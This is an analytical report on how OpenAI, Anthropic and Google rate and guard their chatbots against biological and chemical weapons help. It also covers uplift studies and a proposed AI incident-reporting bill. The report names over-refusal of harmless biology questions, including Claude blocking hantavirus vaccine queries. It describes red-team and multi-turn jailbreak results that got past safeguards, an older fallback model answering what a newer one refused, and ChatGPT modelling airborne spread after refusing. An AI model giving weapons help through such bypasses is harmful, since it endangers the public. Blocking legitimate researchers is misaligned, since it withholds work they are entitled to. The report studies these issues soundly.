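OpenAI says it refers credible dangers to the police, but which cases that covers depends on what it counts as credible. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the model, is no more specific, saying only that the company may notify law enforcement in "extreme cases". Neither statement explains why OpenAI didn't report the user who got instructions for a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents.

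The three companies had said more in April, when they responded to a New York Times report on dangerous answers from chatbots. They said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Their earlier publications about their models are the best guide to their positions in July.

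### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat that could cause severe harm. It reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help.

The rating describes what a model is capable of, not what ChatGPT will tell a user. OpenAI runs some of the tests on versions of the model that don't refuse, to learn what would happen if the safeguards failed. A model rated "High" with good safeguards could be safer to release than a weaker model with poor ones.

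In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on a computer, became the first product OpenAI rated "High". *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company called the rating a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice to severe harm. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was blunter about the idea that models only repeat what a search would find, writing, "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today." His statement is hard to reconcile with the reply about public information that OpenAI and the others gave nine months later.

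The evidence for the rating has grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, so it used four tests of those abilities.

| Test | What the model has to do | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
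|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory scenario | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA | Fix a published procedure that contains a serious error | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions meant to be obscure to outsiders | 80% | 84.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that are not available online | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reached. The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score for the experts' most common answers. GPT-5.6 passed three of the four, but the 84.1% counts every question the model declined to answer as one it could have got right. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. None of the models passed any of the three tests for "Critical".

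These are written tests, and OpenAI doesn't claim they prove a novice could do the work. It again calls the rating a precaution and adds that laboratory studies with people might change it.

### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

The Next Web's "High" rating for GPT-5 conflicts with the autumn 2025 downgrade in The Decoder, perhaps partly because the name "GPT-5" covered several models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower "thinking" model handled harder problems, and a program called a router chose between them for each message.

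OpenAI designated the thinking model "High", but not the fast model. It described the thinking model as "on the cusp" of the threshold and applied the designation mainly to prepare for more capable versions. OpenAI named its later fast models Instant. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the card for a model released in May 2026, describes that model as the first Instant model the company treated as "High".

The Next Web is therefore right about the thinking model at its release and about all three GPT-5.6 models, but the downgrade is unconfirmed. The current GPT-5 card cites research from 2026, so OpenAI has edited it since the release, and it still includes the "High" designation. That is only weak evidence against a downgrade, because a card mainly records how the company assessed a model when it came out.

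OpenAI may have lowered the rating. A company that rates a model "High" as a precaution, without proof, can reasonably revise that rating when better evidence arrives. The Journal's sources may instead have been talking about a newer fast model without the designation, which became a "downgrade" in a short retelling. The second explanation fits the system cards slightly better, but they don't rule out the first.

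The difference could have affected the people in the Journal's story, because the extra safeguards depend on the rating. OpenAI wrote that its system for blocking dangerous biological answers covered all use of the thinking model and its smaller "mini" version. If the router sent a question to the fast model, that system may not have checked the answer.

The bans are slight evidence against this. OpenAI described its scans for users seeking biological weapons as covering the same two thinking models. If those scans led to the bans, at least some of the conversations took place with the most protected models. Retellings of the Journal's story don't identify which models gave the bad answers.

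### The layers around OpenAI's models

With GPT-5, OpenAI partly moved away from training its models to either answer or refuse. It introduced "safe completions", in which the model answers a sensitive question in general terms and leaves out the details that someone could act on. The model was still supposed to refuse direct requests for help with a weapon.

In one test, biology specialists wrote prompts to get forbidden information out of the thinking model. The model by itself answered 92% of them safely, leaving 8% for the other safeguards to catch.

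The filters among those layers work in two steps. A small, fast program first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second model classifies the reply by risk and either shows it to the user or blocks it. This matters in a multi-turn attack because the second model can still block the reply after an attacker has gotten the chatbot to answer.

In OpenAI's tests, the first filter recognized 96% of the conversations about biology. The second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but about 35% of what it flagged there was harmless. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous answers even though this meant blocking more legitimate ones.

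Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI also paid or invited outsiders to attack it:

- Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on it and reported 46 possible ways past the safeguards. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its filter would have blocked those three.
- Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and succeeded in 277, or 0.98%. The filter would have blocked nearly all of the successes that OpenAI reviewed. The system interrupted these attackers about once every four messages.
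- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had inside information about the safeguards and found one method that got past every layer. OpenAI said that it was fixing the flaw and that anyone developing such a method would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

OpenAI therefore knew a year before the Journal's story that skilled people could beat the whole system, which makes Cisco's result less surprising. At the Gray Swan rate of one block every four messages, an attacker should expect about one block in a five-turn conversation. Either Cisco's researchers disguised their requests better than the Gray Swan attackers did, or they were working without the filters, or the filters had become worse or more lenient by 2026.

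OpenAI's standing policy also comes close to answering Cisco. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it is less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer of safeguards. It expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and that frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt them. In the GPT-5 card, the company said such a project would take weeks or months.

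This argument is fairly strong for a biological weapon. Five turns might produce one useful answer, but a project that runs into new problems every week needs many such answers. But the argument depends on the monitoring working and on the banned person not returning with a new account. OpenAI said it had measures against people who use several accounts.

The argument is much weaker for poisons. Someone who wants to poison one person may need only one good answer, and most of ChatGPT's users had asked about poisons. The GPT-5 safeguards also seem to have been designed for a different danger. Their first filter looked for biology, so a question about a purely chemical poison might never have reached the second filter. One of the main categories of forbidden help concerned self-replicating agents, which poisons are not.

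OpenAI had also considered almost the same kind of attack that Cisco later used. The GPT-5 card lists the risk that a user might ask for slightly more detail each time until the answers add up to something dangerous. OpenAI judged this risk low because novices in its safeguard test had not gained significant uplift. But a person can be a novice in biology and very good at manipulating chatbots, as Cisco's researchers may have been. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that a test with ordinary novices covers the risk.

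By July 2026, OpenAI had also added filters for Sol and Terra that monitor the model's activations, the numbers inside it that change as it composes a reply. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Other automated systems look for signs of misuse across several conversations.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated searches for general ways to get past the safeguards. It also tested the models against simulated attackers that adapt and escalate over a conversation. Sol by itself resisted these attackers about as well as its predecessor did.

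The versions OpenAI released in August kept the "High" rating and the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*. OpenAI added no safeguards in that release in response to the Journal's story.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have similar policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, and tie stronger protections to them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, also as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold.

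Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses filters that are separate from the model. An ordinary user ran into one in May 2026. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post on the forum Hacker News, pell described asking Claude how it would develop a vaccine against hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. Instead of an answer, pell received a notice that Opus 4.7's safety filters had flagged the chat and that these filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". The notice included an option to continue with Sonnet 4, an older and less capable model.

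The filter switches the conversation from the strongest model to a weaker one, which presumably could do less harm, instead of simply refusing. A legitimate user still gets some help, though not from the model they chose.

Anthropic also monitors how people use Claude. In September it said it had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons development, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. As far as outsiders know, none of these safeguards stopped Cisco's researchers in July, though the researchers may not have faced them at all.

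Google is the hardest of the three to assess because the coverage includes nothing from the company about Gemini's biological safeguards beyond the general assurance it gave in April. Google arguably had the most to explain, given Gemini 3 Pro's high multi-turn rate in Cisco's May study, though that rate wasn't specific to biology.

### The case against stricter refusals

According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives warned against the simplest response to the Journal's findings, making the models refuse more, because it would hinder health researchers. Frequent refusals are also bad for business, but that doesn't make the concern about researchers false.

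OpenAI, however, had written in the GPT-5 card that its policy erred on the side of caution and that it expected to refuse harmless questions more often than leak dangerous information. The company's own figures show how this balance changed in later models. In the table, "severe" requests are the most dangerous ones, and "dual-use" requests concern knowledge that can be used for good or harm.

| Model | Severe: safe reply | Dual-use: safe reply | Harmless: not refused |
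|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

Stricter safeguards can lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe replies to severe requests than GPT-5.2, but it refused about 30% of harmless ones, twice as many as GPT-5.2.

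GPT-5.5 then cut refusals of harmless questions to about 8% and handled severe requests almost as safely as before, though it did worse on dual-use ones. Most of that improvement did not require giving up safety. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like a trade of safety for convenience, because refusals of harmless questions nearly disappeared while unsafe replies to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI acknowledges "a slight safety regression". It is unknown whether the executives' warning had anything to do with this.

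An outside test found a similar imbalance. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, found that Sol correctly answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best performers on the same test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, with the help of filters. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for SecureBio's assessment, so the 66% mostly reflects the model's own refusals.

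The 66% is also lower than OpenAI's own figures partly because OpenAI counts a vague, harmless answer to a dangerous question as safe, while SecureBio was looking for a refusal.

Together these results suggest that OpenAI had come to rely on the filters for much of the protection and let the model itself be more helpful. That could be sensible, because a filter that reads the finished answer has more information than a model deciding whether to begin one, and OpenAI can adjust the filter without retraining the model. But it also makes a gap in the filters more serious.

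### Claude and the cruise-ship outbreak

The coverage's example against stricter safeguards is the CDC's trouble with Claude, which The Next Web connects with a hantavirus outbreak. According to the CDC, the outbreak involved Andes virus, a type of hantavirus, among passengers and crew of the cruise ship M/V Hondius in the Atlantic. The US citizens who might have been exposed finished 42 days of monitoring on 21 June 2026.

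There is much less evidence for the part about Claude. The CDC's summary of the outbreak doesn't mention Claude. No first-hand account by the agency's staff has been found, nor any report of how the problem ended or whether it delayed the response. The story comes from The Next Web and Digi.no, which both retold the Journal's article.

It is also unclear how CDC staff were using Claude at all. The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had cut its employees off from Claude before the outbreak, as NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reported. The department acted after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

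The CDC may have regained access by the time of the outbreak, or some of its staff may have used personal accounts. Claude could not have distinguished staff on personal accounts from other users, so it would have applied the same safeguards to them.

The post by pell makes the story more believable, because it shows one of Claude's filters blocking a harmless question about the same kind of virus. It also casts some doubt on Digi.no's explanation that Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen", since pell's question does not contain that word. The filter was probably reacting to the subject, and the CDC's staff may have noticed the word because it appeared repeatedly in the questions Claude refused.

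If so, the safeguard was less crude than a list of banned words, but harder to fix. Anthropic could delete a word from a list in minutes, but it would need many examples of both vaccine development and weapons development to teach a filter the difference.

Continuing with an older model would have helped people responding to an outbreak somewhat, if Claude offered them that option. But they would still have been using a weaker model when a better one might have mattered most.

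## Whether chatbot answers help an attacker

Stricter refusals hinder researchers, so they are justified only if the withheld answers would have helped someone do harm. Biologists and the AI companies had been arguing publicly about whether such answers help since late April 2026, when The New York Times reported on chatbots that had discussed biological weapons with scientists. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the full article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

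### The April conversations

The report opens with David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment, then gave a plan for releasing it in a public place. He was most alarmed that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product. He said the company added some safeguards after his test, but not enough.

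Relman was testing an unreleased product, so his experience is weak evidence about what the public could get. Other scientists gave the Times more than a dozen conversations, some with publicly available models. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared examples from all three chatbots Cisco later tested. Gemini compared threats to livestock by the economic damage they could do, and Claude described a new toxin. ChatGPT refused to model how airborne material spreads, on the grounds that the information was too easy to misuse, and then modelled it anyway.

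An unnamed scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist found errors in the 8,000-word response but thought it could still have greatly helped someone with bad intentions.

Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years, and has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. His background affects what we can conclude from the transcripts, though not whether they are real. An expert knows which follow-up question to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. A novice who typed the same first message might have got a much less useful answer, or an equally useful one without realizing it.

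The Times also showed the conversations to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he also worried about experienced people using AI.

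### How the companies replied

Esvelt claimed that a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin for use on people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, responded by distinguishing "plausible-sounding text" from "what they'd need to act". OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT's modelling did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its own biologists had reviewed the Gemini conversations and found the information public and harmless.

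Each company was judging its own product, and the Times report includes no analysis from any of them that an outsider could check. Readers also couldn't check the scientists' side, because the Times left out the most dangerous details.

Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the one about the virus. This is slightly inconsistent with the claim that the material was harmless, though a company may reasonably restrict something as a precaution. Sanderford similarly conceded that Anthropic accepted some over-refusal to be safe. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, the developers also stressed that many of the tests used earlier versions of their models.

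However, older versions sometimes remain available. When the Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier model, much as it had when pell asked about a hantavirus vaccine. The earlier model then discussed the microbe in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic offers the switch on purpose because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That may be true on average, but in this case the older model answered a question the newer one had refused.

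The report also describes one real case. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a poison for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, the information was already online. Even if it was, the suspect evidently found it convenient to ask a chatbot. It is not known whether the answers brought the plot closer to success.

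### Comments after the July story

The July coverage appears to have cited only one outside expert by name, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, and it paraphrased Chaudhry's comments. Chaudhry mentioned help with planning, obtaining materials, and dealing with failed experiments.

The source of these remarks doesn't connect them with Cisco. No named expert from outside the company appears to have commented on the five-turn test. CybersecAsia mentioned the test but included no outside opinion on it, and Digi.no named no outside expert on any part of the story. One likely reason is that Cisco had published nothing for a biologist to assess.

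CybersecAsia reported that unnamed people, including biological-weapons researchers and current and former employees of AI companies, had seen more questions about mass violence. They said chatbots were offering "plausible strategies" for large attacks. Sanderford also used the word "plausible", and her objection still applies because a strategy can look plausible and fail.

### What a breached safeguard doesn't measure

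For any particular person, uplift can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{with the chatbot}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{without it})$$

Cisco's test established that someone could get an answer, but it estimated neither probability. The answer raises the first probability only if it is right, the person recognizes that it is right and can follow it, and everything else in the project works too. The second probability depends on what the person could have done with search engines, textbooks and helpful acquaintances, so Pearl's comparison with books is relevant here.

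A chatbot can also help an attacker when no safeguard fails. It might refuse every question about weapons but still teach someone ordinary laboratory techniques that they later misuse.

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare two similar groups of people, only one of which has the chatbot. Two studies from February 2026, five months before the Journal's story, made this comparison.

### Novices in a laboratory

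By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was doing better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the researchers behind the larger study recalled in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that nobody knew whether this would let a novice do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was worried its coming models could give such help, or "novice uplift", unless it added protections.

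*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which began a week later in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher.

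The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core of the trial. The virus was a harmless stand-in, but the steps resembled those for making a dangerous one. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

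The AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The models ran without their safety filters, so participants had, in effect, the same access as someone who had already bypassed those filters.

The trial's main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The researchers had assumed completion rates when they planned the trial, and a separate survey had asked subject specialists and experienced forecasters for predictions.

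| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Survey forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished. Experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the AI group did slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with this few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

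The results suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is less convincing than the planned comparison because they built the model after seeing how few people had finished.

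About 53 people in the AI group grew cells, compared with about 42 in the internet group, but this didn't lead to more people completing the sequence. Four of those in the AI group completed it, compared with five in the internet group.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. For tasks like keeping a dish of cells free of contamination, watching someone do it may be better than reading about it.

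The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The team also registered its main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from, so there was little room to influence the result.

### Novices at a computer

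The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect with models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices worked on difficult biology problems that they could solve at a desk. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions on virology to programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

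Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

This is a serious problem for the argument that chatbots only repeat public information, because the comparison group could search the same internet in the time allowed and still did far worse. Chatbots evidently help a great deal with finding the facts, working out which apply and putting them together, even if Google is right that every fact in its conversations was already published somewhere.

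Safeguards were not much of an obstacle in this study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for good or harm. Most such information is ordinary biology that no developer would want to block, so the figure doesn't measure how often safeguards failed. But it does suggest that much of the uplift comes from answers that a stricter refusal policy would still allow.

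### Was it the hands or the advice?

Chatbots helped novices enormously with desk-based tasks but at most modestly in the laboratory. Sceptics attribute the difference to tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from instructions. If they are right, more capable chatbots won't change much until they can teach manual skills better.

Shortly before the laboratory results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments relying on the tacit-knowledge barrier can create false confidence. Their paper, written for RAND, an American research organisation, examines past cases. These include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work and built a bomb, and earlier attempts to write down the steps for producing viruses. Brent and McKelvey used the cases to list the elements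 that make a technical project succeed, and argued that a chatbot can put those elements into words. They then questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn dangerous practical work without a teacher. But it is a single success in chemistry, with no count of the people who tried something similar and failed. It weakens the tacit-knowledge argument, but because it took place years before ChatGPT existed, it also supports the other sceptical argument, that people who want this information can get it anyway.

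The dialogues have the same weakness as Esvelt's. Brent and McKelvey judged the instructions, but no novice tried to follow them. Hong and colleagues came closer to testing this, using newer models without filters, and 73 of the 77 people with AI didn't finish the tasks. Brent and McKelvey could fairly answer that they meant motivated users, while Hong's participants were mostly students paid by the hour who weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. The average result for 77 people is also weak evidence of what the most capable one could do.

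*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offered a different explanation in November. The three researchers and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks and focused on the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and the right method for joining them before doing any work by hand. A good enough model could have made both choices correctly from the files alone.

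In the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. Since only 12 completed the task, it looked as if 44 people had failed at the laboratory work itself. But many had requested several pieces at once, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different count:

- 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt.
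- 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method.
- 29 used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

That raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The 29 may have been more careful and more skilled in general, so the others might not have matched their rate even with perfect advice. If they had, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. Doubling the success rate at this task would have been a substantial improvement, though most of the AI group would still have failed.

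Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong, so the reanalysis mostly changes how much of the failure to attribute to these errors. This matters because bad advice is a barrier that disappears as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on testing models rather than people.

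Sanderford's distinction between plausible text and usable help described the mid-2025 models well. They gave novices confident answers that were wrong, and many novices couldn't tell. The distinction is a weaker defence of later models that answer correctly.

"Tacit knowledge" may also be too broad a term. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to follow a whole procedure or spot common failures takes weeks to months. They estimate months to years for learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, and years for learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last skill is a real obstacle, but argue that the simplest routes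 to misuse don't require it.

The laboratory trial supports the first part of this. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive in eight weeks with no teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. The trial gives less support to the second part, because nearly everyone failed to complete all the steps in sequence. Jia and colleagues point to the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biology, but those students generally have mentors and the support of a school or university.

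Nine of the near-beginners, about 6%, completed a simplified version of the work in 156 hours, most of them without AI. Someone else had paid for and set up their laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to arrange without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues did not include that step in the study, and they caution that their results don't show that a participant could carry out a whole project independently.

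### People who already have the skills

Both studies were about novices. Neither gave AI to trained biologists, although Kuhn, Palacios and Chaudhry were all concerned about people with experience.

Trained people may get more out of a chatbot than the novices did, because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, which the novices often couldn't. Chaudhry's example of a group learning from a failed experiment also involves the skills that Jia and colleagues consider hardest. But trained people need less help, and a chatbot may mostly tell them what they already know.

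How much this matters depends on how many novices and how many trained biologists would try. Suppose a chatbot triples a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. For every thousand people who try in each group, that is two more successes among the novices and a hundred more among the biologists. The novices would add more successes only if more than fifty times as many of them tried. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a small relative gain for a skilled group could easily be worse than a large one for beginners. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that the five cases of concerning research Anthropic disclosed in September all involved scientists.

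The laboratory trial tested the steps for making a virus, so its low success rate is little reassurance about poisons, which most of the questions in the Journal's story were about.

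## Proposals in Congress on reporting, shutdown and DNA screening

No US federal law requires AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons or about plans that could endanger the public, CybersecAsia noted in an article on the Journal's story. OpenAI knew which accounts had asked ChatGPT for the answers, but it could decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

CybersecAsia and Digi.no also described bills in Congress on AI incidents and shutdowns. Most of these bills would not have required OpenAI to call the police about a user who asks for help with a poisoning, because they deal with what models can do or have done.

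### Whether companies should have to report users

A ban alone is weak protection, because the person can move to another company's chatbot, and the second company won't know what the first one saw. Police can find out things that a company can't, such as whether the person has bought materials or threatened anyone before. The clearest example is the user who spoke of killing their parents, because if the threat was real, OpenAI may have been the only outsider who knew about it. A legal duty to report would also take the decision away from a company that has reasons to avoid publicity about its product's failures.

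The main argument against requiring companies to report users is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and many would stop if they expected the company to pass conversations to the police. Some would switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, so developers could miss the people they most need to notice. If companies had to report only what they knew about, they might also monitor conversations less closely.

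Any system that monitors a large number of chatbot users for attackers will have a problem with false alarms, because attackers are so rare. In a hypothetical example, ten million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless users would produce about 1,000 false reports and nine true ones, so fewer than 1% of the reports would concern someone planning an attack.

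Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false reports, but they would often have only the conversation to judge intent from. A novelist, a student and a poisoner might all type the same question, as might someone who had read the Journal's story and wanted to see whether ChatGPT would still answer. CybersecAsia reported that it was unclear whether similar requests to other companies' chatbots came from people with bad intentions or from people testing the systems.

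These objections are strongest against a duty to report everyone who raises a dangerous subject. A narrower duty could cover only users who say they want to hurt someone and seek the means to do it. It would have covered the user who spoke of killing their parents, and it would produce far fewer reports. But it would miss anyone careful enough to keep quiet about their plans, probably including some of the most dangerous people.

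The coverage contains little of this debate. The closest thing to an industry objection concerns a different AI bill. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the bill's data-sharing rules could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hedger was worried about entrepreneurs' records, not the privacy of chatbot users.

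### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 25 June, a month before the Journal's story. Digi.no dates a Moran bill on reporting dangerous threats to May, but this is almost certainly the same bill. Digi.no's description fits the June bill, the official House record gives the June date, and there is no sign of another Moran bill from May.

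Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS, which relayed a Reuters report. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which models and developers it covered. A developer would then have seven days to file a report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of several things had happened:

- A model tried to escape human oversight, deceive its testers or resist being shut down.
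- Someone stole or tried to steal the files that make up a model, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- A model proved able to give serious help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- A model, unprompted, showed that it could greatly speed up AI research.
- Serious harm of one of these kinds was likely, and only luck prevented it.

Commerce could add further categories. It could also fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

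The 48-hour deadline mentioned in summaries of the bill applies to Commerce, not the developer. Commerce would have that long to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs when a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Commerce would also have to make developers report such cases in less than the usual seven days, so Congress would hear within nine days of the developer finding out.

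For weapons, the bill focuses on a model's capabilities. A developer would report that its model could help people make such a weapon when they otherwise couldn't, if the resulting risk to national security or public safety was serious. For GPT-5, a report might have added little to what was already public, since OpenAI had published its "High" designation for the thinking model on release.

The category for lucky escapes comes closer to the events in the Journal's story. Its examples of luck include "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user", which could cover a case where a chatbot gives accurate weapon instructions to someone who turns out to be merely curious. On this reading, OpenAI might have had to tell Commerce within a week that its safeguards had failed, even though nobody was hurt. But the harm must have been likely and a serious risk to the public, so a plan to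 poison two people might not qualify.

The bill could also indirectly bring a user to the attention of the police, because a developer's report would have to include any "known or suspected threat actor" and Commerce could share the report with law enforcement. But a user's request alone wouldn't trigger the duty to report. If someone announced a planned attack and ChatGPT refused to help, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because the safeguards would have worked.

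A result like Cisco's also wouldn't automatically have to be reported, because the bill has no category for outsiders getting past a model's refusals. The developer would have to report it only if the answers showed that the model could give serious uplift, which the coverage of Cisco's test doesn't establish.

Moran's bill aims to encourage developers to report candidly by exempting their reports from public-records laws and barring governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Governments could still use the information to deal with the danger. This is a sensible way to get companies to admit failures early, but it could leave the public as dependent on leaks as it was in July.

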